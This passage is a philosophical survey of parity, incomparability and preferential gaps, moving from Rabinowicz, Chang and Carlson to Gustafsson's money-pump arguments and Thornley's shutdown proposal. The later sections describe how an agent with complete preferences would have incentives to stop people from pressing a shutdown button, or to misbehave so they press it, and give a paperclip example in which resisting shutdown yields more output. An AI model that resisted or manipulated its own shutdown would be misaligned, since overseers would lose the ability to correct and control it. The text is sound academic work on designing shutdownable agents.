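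John Broome objected that whatever a person does, she must in some sense have been disposed to do it. Rabinowicz replies that he means a disposition to make a deliberate, reasoned choice, and that not all choices are like this. The would-be clarinettist, who stays torn after looking into both careers, seems to have a preferential gap in this sense. The careers may still be on a par, since parity depends on which preferences are permissible, not on whether she has one.

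On this definition, two things are incomparable only if we ought to have a preferential gap between them. Rabinowicz considers whether a permissible gap should be enough, and argues by analogy that it should not. We call something undesirable only if people ought not to desire it, not merely because they are permitted not to desire it. He therefore calls things weakly incomparable when a gap is merely permissible. Chang's definition, by contrast, does not mention preferences.

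Incomparable things are easy to find when they are of very different kinds. For example, it makes no sense to prefer a person to a state of affairs or to be indifferent between them. But Rabinowicz doubts that any two things are incomparable if the covering consideration applies to both. It is plausible that a person is permitted to leave a conflict of reasons unresolved, but odd to say that she is required to.

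Rabinowicz's best candidate for incomparability is the dilemma in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother at Auschwitz must choose which of her two children will live. It seems wrong for her to prefer saving one child, and also wrong for her to be indifferent. But Rabinowicz asks whether these attitudes would be irrational or only immoral. If they are only immoral, the case is not an example of incomparability. The moral reading seems more natural, because a preference troubles us as a betrayal of the other child, and it would be just as much a betrayal if the two outcomes were equally bad.

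### Preferring without judging better

Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud objected to the definition of parity. Someone who prefers Mozart to Michelangelo usually seems to think that Mozart is better. If the two are on a par, that judgement is false. So if a preference includes such a judgement, the definition permits people to believe something false.

Treating preferences as dispositions to choose does not fully answer this, because Rabinowicz requires the choice to be a reasoned one. A person who chooses Mozart for reasons presumably thinks the reasons for Mozart are stronger. Rabinowicz (2009) suggests in *Values Compared* that a preference is more like a perception than a judgement. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and similarly Mozart may appear better to someone who judges the two to be on a par. This removes the contradiction, but it makes the preference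 look like an illusion, and it is odd to call an illusion a fitting response to the two artists.

His 2011 reply is more convincing. A person can think that the reasons for Mozart are stronger on the weights she has adopted and still admit that other weights are just as justifiable. She then has no reason to say that Mozart is better.

Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements*, argues that three of Rabinowicz's responses fail. Rossi amends Rabinowicz's account to say that when two things are on a par, the opposite preferences are permissible only in a relative sense. He bases this on the difference between a sufficient reason for a preference and a decisive one. The amended account has more relations than Rabinowicz's fifteen.

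Gustafsson objects instead that every value relation should have a matching preference relation. "Better" matches preference and "equally good" matches indifference, but on Rabinowicz's definition no single attitude matches parity. Rossi (2015), in *Value and Preference Relations*, defends Rabinowicz on this point. The demand for a match does seem to need an argument, because the definition explains parity well in terms of two permissible attitudes.

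### Degrees of favouring

*Value Relations Revisited* (Rabinowicz 2012) changes the account of preference. It derives a person's preference between two things from the degree to which she favours each one, instead of treating the preference as a single attitude to both. She prefers x to y if she favours x to a greater degree, and she has a preferential gap if the two degrees differ but neither is greater. The definitions in terms of K are unchanged, but each ordering in K now comes from a permissible way of assigning degrees of favouring.

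This removes several difficulties. Someone who favours Mozart more need not have compared him with Michelangelo, so she need not judge that he is better. It also no longer matters that nobody can literally choose Mozart over Michelangelo, only whose work to enjoy. Finally, preference is now transitive because "greater" is. In the 2008 model, "better" was transitive only because rationality forbids intransitive preferences, although most philosophers think it is transitive by its meaning.

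Incomparability also becomes easier to find. Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa both deserve admiration, but Rabinowicz thinks they deserve such different kinds that the degrees cannot be compared, so he concludes that the two are incomparable in value. This example raises a problem for his treatment of Mozart and Michelangelo. A great composer and a great sculptor might also call for different kinds of admiration, and the two artists could then turn out to be incomparable instead of on a par. Rabinowicz needs some account of how different two attitudes must be before their degrees can no longer be compared.

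### Defining parity without preferences

Chang compares parity to distance. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, but this distance favours neither city. She suggests that two things can likewise differ in value without the difference favouring either of them. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that one city cannot have more distance than another, whereas one thing can have more goodness than another. He proposes a definition that uses only the relation "better than".

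Carlson defines parity using the relation "almost better". An item x is almost better than an item y if x is not better than y, but either everything better than x is better than y or everything worse than y is worse than x. Two items are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third item is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other.

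Suppose that the orchestra career with a salary of 200,000 dollars a year is not better than the law career, but that any improvement on it would be. It is then almost better than the law career, and it is clearly better than the orchestra career at 60,000. So the orchestra career at 60,000 is on a par with the law career.

Rabinowicz replies that Carlson's definition can count incomparable things as on a par. For example, if only x, y and z exist, and z is better than x but nothing else is better than anything else, then z is trivially almost better than y, because nothing is better than z. So x and y are on a par by Carlson's definition, even if one ought to have a gap between them. This example has limited force, because Carlson's definition ranges over all possible bearers of a value, not just three. A more serious weakness is that Carlson needs a strengthened version of Chang's chaining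 argument to show that the things his definition counts as on a par are comparable. He accepts that without it his definition may not be sufficient for parity.

Chang rejects any definition of value in terms of choice or preference. In her view, how two things compare is distinct from how a person ought to respond to them, and any link between the two needs a substantive argument. Her example is satisficing, the view that it is sometimes not a mistake to choose a good enough option over the best one. Chang does not hold this view, but she thinks Gert should not be able to refute it just by defining "better" as what it would be a mistake not to choose.

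Rabinowicz answers with a case from Michael Slote, a defender of satisficing. A hotel manager gives a poor family an ordinary room, although he considers the presidential suite better. Rabinowicz says that the suite is better as accommodation, but that as a shelter the room is at least as good as the suite, or on a par with it. This explains the manager's choice, but a satisficer could hold the covering consideration fixed and still insist that an option need only be good enough.

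Chang's broader point is also hard to dismiss. It is natural to say that one ought to prefer the better career because it is better, whereas defenders of the fitting-attitude analysis have to say that the reasons lie in the pay, the music and so on. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, many defenders now present the analysis as an account of what value is, not of what the word means. Chang's claim that the concepts are distinct is less damaging to that version, because distinct concepts can refer to the same thing, as those of water and H₂O do.

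## Preferential gaps, and the sense in which Thornley uses the term

Raz, Chang and Rabinowicz all ask how two things compare in value. Decision theorists mostly ask which of them an agent prefers, which may be the worse one. Their standard account, expected utility theory, holds that a rational agent's preferences fit a single function, which gives each outcome a number called its utility. The agent prefers whichever option has the higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

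The theory's completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The would-be clarinettist seems to violate it, since she prefers neither career and fails Savage's test for indifference.

### Gaps in a ranking

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls her attitude a preferential gap. He defines it, along with preference and indifference, by the relation "at least as preferred as":

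- An agent prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y, but Y is not at least as preferred as X.
- She is indifferent if each is at least as preferred as the other.
- She has a preferential gap if neither is at least as preferred as the other.

Completeness excludes the last case. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them, so completeness does not require anyone to have thought about every pair of options, just as a pocket calculator can work out sums without storing a list of them. A student who has never thought about law or music has a gap between them if she would rank neither at least as high as the other after comparing them, not merely because she hasn't thought about them.

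These definitions alone make little practical difference. If we took someone whose preferences fit expected utility theory and relabelled all her indifference as gaps, she could go on choosing exactly as before and would be no easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that an agent has a gap between two options only if she would still lack a preference after one of them was replaced by at least one souring of it. A souring is an option just like the original but certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about, such as the same career with ten dollars less. If every souring would produce a preference, he treats the agent as indifferent.

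He also assumes that if a person's gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, then rationally it should also remain when the other is made worse by some small amount. He defends this assumption on the grounds that the person is perplexed about how the two options compare, and this kind of perplexity should be symmetrical.

### Gaps in what an agent chooses

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the term "preferential gap" in his work on artificial agents. "Preference" can refer to a disposition to choose one thing, to feel happier about getting it, to represent it as more rewarding, or to judge it better. *The Shutdown Problem* uses only the first sense. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y. It lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

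An agent that lacks a preference between two options is indifferent if every sweetening or souring of either option would give it a preference. It has a preferential gap if it would still lack a preference after at least one sweetening or souring. In Thornley's example, a person has no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown at particular salaries. If she would still have no preference after the clown's salary rose by a dollar, she has a preferential gap.

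Thornley also uses "souring" more broadly than Gustafsson does. Thornley counts any option that the agent disprefers to X as a souring of X, however little the two have in common, and any option it prefers to X as a sweetening.

Ice cream provides a simpler case, which Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses to show that no single utility function fits such preferences. A customer lacks a preference between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. But she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If one function described her preferences, then:

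1. Pistachio and plain mint would have the same utility, because she lacks a preference between them.
2. Pistachio and mint with chips would have the same utility, for the same reason.
3. So plain mint and mint with chips would have the same utility.
4. But mint with chips must have the higher utility, because she prefers it.

Two functions together can fit her preferences. One ranks pistachio above both kinds of mint, the other ranks it below both, and she prefers one option to another only when both functions rank it higher. This resembles Rabinowicz's class of permissible orderings, except that the functions describe what one customer prefers, not what anyone may prefer.

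### Gaps, parity and incomparability

Both definitions apply the test from the small-improvement argument to preferences. Neither requires that the two options be equal in value, on a par or incomparable, or that anyone else may prefer either of them. Thornley's definition also does not require the unresolved conflict of reasons that a gap involves for Rabinowicz, so a machine that picks at random without recognizing any reasons can have a gap in Thornley's sense. Gustafsson's version is closer to ordinary psychology, since it involves a mental ranking and he expects some perplexity behind the gap.

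An agent can therefore have a preferential gap between things of unequal value. Suppose a man sometimes buys one painkiller and sometimes another that works better, and a ten-cent discount on either doesn't change this. He has a preferential gap between the two drugs even though one is better.

An agent can also lack a gap between things that are on a par. A woman who would reliably choose music over law as a career prefers music, even if the two careers are on a par for her. The same is true of things that are incomparable in Rabinowicz's sense, because a person may lack a gap that they ought to have. Someone's gap is therefore weak evidence about value, as the clarinettist's hesitation was.

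### One, two or three lumps of sugar

Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. She cares only about taste and likes her coffee sweet, so she prefers three lumps to one. He calls her indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three.

On Thornley's definition, she has a gap in both cases. She lacks a preference between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three to one. Three lumps is therefore a sweetening of one, and her lack of preference between one and two survives when three lumps replace one. One lump is likewise a souring of three, and her lack of preference between two and three survives when one lump replaces three.

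Thornley says in a note that his definitions differ slightly from the usual ones. They agree if "at least as preferred as" is transitive and there are enough options to test with. The coffee drinker violates the first condition because one lump is at least as preferred as two, and two as three, but one is not at least as preferred as three. Gustafsson thinks that preferences like hers are irrational, but people may well have such tastes. The second condition would fail in a world that contained only an apple and an orange. With nothing to sweeten or sour either fruit, Thornley's definition would count any lack of preference between them as indifference.

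"Indifferent" seems the more natural description of the coffee drinker. She has no difficulty comparing the cups and sees no conflicting reasons, and her pattern of choices comes entirely from the limits of her sense of taste. This does little harm to Thornley's project, because he needs only a name for a pattern of choice. But an agent can have a preferential gap in Thornley's sense without facing a hard comparison.

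### Why Thornley wants gaps

Thornley aims to solve what AI researchers call the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He compares the agent's possible runs, each consisting of everything it might do and encounter until it shuts down, and proves a simple theorem about agents with complete preferences.

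Suppose the agent's job is to make money. It makes one dollar in one long run and two dollars in another of the same length. To be useful, it must prefer the second. Now compare both with a short run, in which someone presses the button earlier.

1. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between the short run and the one-dollar run. By completeness it is indifferent, so any sweetening of the one-dollar run gives it a preference. The two-dollar run is a sweetening, so the agent prefers the two-dollar run to the short run.
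2. Suppose instead that it lacks a preference between the short run and the two-dollar run. By completeness it is again indifferent. The one-dollar run is a souring of the two-dollar run, so the agent prefers the short run to the one-dollar run.
3. So the agent can lack a preference between the short run and at most one of the long runs.

Adding long runs that earn three dollars, four dollars and so on does not change this. The agent can lack a preference between the short run and at most one of these long runs, so it will often care when it shuts down. It then has some incentive to stop people from pressing the button if it prefers a longer run, or to get them to press it, perhaps by misbehaving, if it prefers a shorter one.

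Thornley therefore proposes to train agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would reliably choose a long run that earns two dollars over an equally long run that earns one. But it would have a preferential gap between any long run and any short one, even if the short run earned a million dollars.

Thornley's agents have globally incomplete preferences between runs of different length, because no sweetening, however large, gives them a preference. Human preferences are incomplete only locally, within some band of salaries for example, since enough money would make most people reliably choose to be a clown.

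Real agents are rarely certain how long a run will last, so Thornley also needs a claim about probabilities. Suppose a shop gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. A customer who lacks a preference between the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley likewise expects a competent agent that lacks a preference between run lengths not to give anything up to make one length more likely than another.

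He illustrates this with an agent that makes paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of a short run with one paperclip and a 10 per cent chance of a longer run with three. If it resists, it has a 10 per cent chance of a short run with none and a 90 per cent chance of a longer run with two. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. But for each length of run, allowing shutdown produces one more paperclip, so an agent that will not accept fewer paperclips at each length in order to change the length allows shutdown.

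Both of these options leave some chance of each length. Thornley argues that the options of any competent agent in the outside world will be like this, and he lets his agents have preferences between such options. He says in a note that their preferences in deployment are therefore complete, although they still have gaps between particular runs of different length. In the paper, he mostly writes of agents that "lack a preference". The January 2026 version defines a preferential gap in another note, with no change in substance, and the abstract of the July 2026 version describes the proposal without mentioning gaps.

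*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce the performance of AI models too much. Thorstad also thinks that arguments that the problem is difficult need further assumptions, for example about whether an agent's goals include human welfare. These objections concern the usefulness of agents with preferential gaps, not the definition of a gap. A more general objection is that any agent with gaps is irrational.

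### Trading down

Gustafsson argues for completeness with a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew every offer in advance. Suppose the ice cream customer has mint with chips (A). The seller offers to swap it for pistachio (B), and then the pistachio for plain mint (A−). She has a gap between pistachio and each kind of mint, so neither swap goes against her preferences. If she accepts both, she ends up with plain mint when she could have kept the mint with chips. Chang's interior designer, who ended up in banking without the bonus, made trades of the same form.

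Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump because only one option gets worse. He does not think this pump is enough. The customer might refuse the second swap, in which case the seller would only have traded pistachio for mint with chips. She should also refuse the first swap as a precaution, because accepting it might leave her with plain mint, which is worse than the mint with chips she already has, and cannot leave her with anything she prefers.

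His stronger pump turns this caution against her. It needs two more options, a small plain mint (A−−) and a small pistachio (B−). Each is worse than the full-sized version, but she still has a gap between any kind of mint and any kind of pistachio. Holding mint with chips, she will receive up to four offers to swap it, first for plain mint, then for the small plain mint, then for pistachio and finally for the small pistachio. The offers stop as soon as she accepts one. She reasons backwards from the last:

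1. At the fourth offer, she would choose between mint with chips and the small pistachio. She has a gap between them, so she might take either.
2. At the third offer, refusing pistachio might leave her with the small pistachio, which is worse, and could not get her anything she prefers to pistachio. Caution tells her to accept.
3. At the second offer, she therefore faces a choice between the small plain mint and pistachio. She has a gap between them too, so she might take either.
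4. At the first offer, refusing plain mint might leave her with the small plain mint, which is worse, and could not get her anything she prefers to plain mint. Caution tells her to accept.

She therefore gives up her chips at once, although she could have kept them by refusing all four offers. It doesn't matter to Gustafsson that no ice cream seller behaves like this. He holds that if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, it is always irrational to have those preferences.

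### Keeping to a plan

The customer could plan to refuse all four offers and keep to the plan. Thornley gives this kind of reply to money pumps. One policy he has suggested is that an agent never choose an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. Under this policy, after giving up mint with chips for pistachio, the customer would refuse plain mint. In the longer series, if she refused plain mint she would also refuse the small plain mint, and likewise for pistachio and the small pistachio.

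The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent looks ahead. Suppose the policy forbids an option because it is worse than X, which the agent turned down earlier. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences only if every other option still available were worse than the forbidden one. By transitivity, every available option would then be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned X down.

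Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves related results about a rule for choosing between plans. From the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier stage. Agents that follow this rule avoid sure losses without choosing against their preferences, even under uncertainty.

One possible objection is that a rule of this kind removes the gaps. A customer who has swapped her chips for pistachio will now reliably choose pistachio over plain mint, and on Thornley's definition, reliable choice is preference. Petersen answers a similar objection with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. Similarly, the customer might still take either pistachio or plain mint if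 the seller offered her just those two at the start. Petersen concedes that when an agent meets options it had never considered, the rule may fill some of its gaps, but he proves a limit on how many.

Gustafsson considers six versions of the idea that agents can keep to their plans, and rejects them all as defences against money pumps. Most require the agent to choose against its preferences, change them, or care about its past plans for their own sake. Under the version closest to Thornley's, an agent should follow its plan unless it prefers not to. Gustafsson accepts that this never requires a choice against preference. But it blocks his argument only if abandoning the plan is irrational, and he doesn't see why it would be.

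Suppose the customer has refused three offers and must now choose between mint with chips and the small pistachio. She planned to keep the mint. Her only reason for not planning to take the small pistachio was that she could have had a full-sized one. The full-sized one is no longer on offer, and Gustafsson regards the lost opportunity as a sunk cost. Since she has no preference between the two remaining options, he thinks it would not be irrational for her to take the small pistachio. She therefore cannot rule it out when she reasons backwards, and the pump works again.

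His argument also requires that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, any irrational series of choices she makes contains at least one irrational choice. Rabinowicz offers a counterexample. Suppose the customer is undecided between two rankings, one with pistachio first and one with it last. Swapping mint with chips for pistachio is acceptable on the first ranking, and swapping pistachio for plain mint is acceptable on the second. But both rankings put plain mint below mint with chips, so it would be irrational to make both swaps. Gustafsson replies that if neither swap is irrational, the irrationality of the pair never gives the customer any guidance. This doesn't seem to follow, because the customer can remember the first swap when the seller offers the second. Whether she should take it into account is the same question as whether her lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

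Thornley can leave that question open because he wants to know how an artificial agent will behave, not what rationality requires of it. An agent that reliably kept to its plans would lose nothing in these trades, even if abandoning those plans would not be irrational. And if his agents have complete preferences in deployment, they will not face this kind of money pump there.
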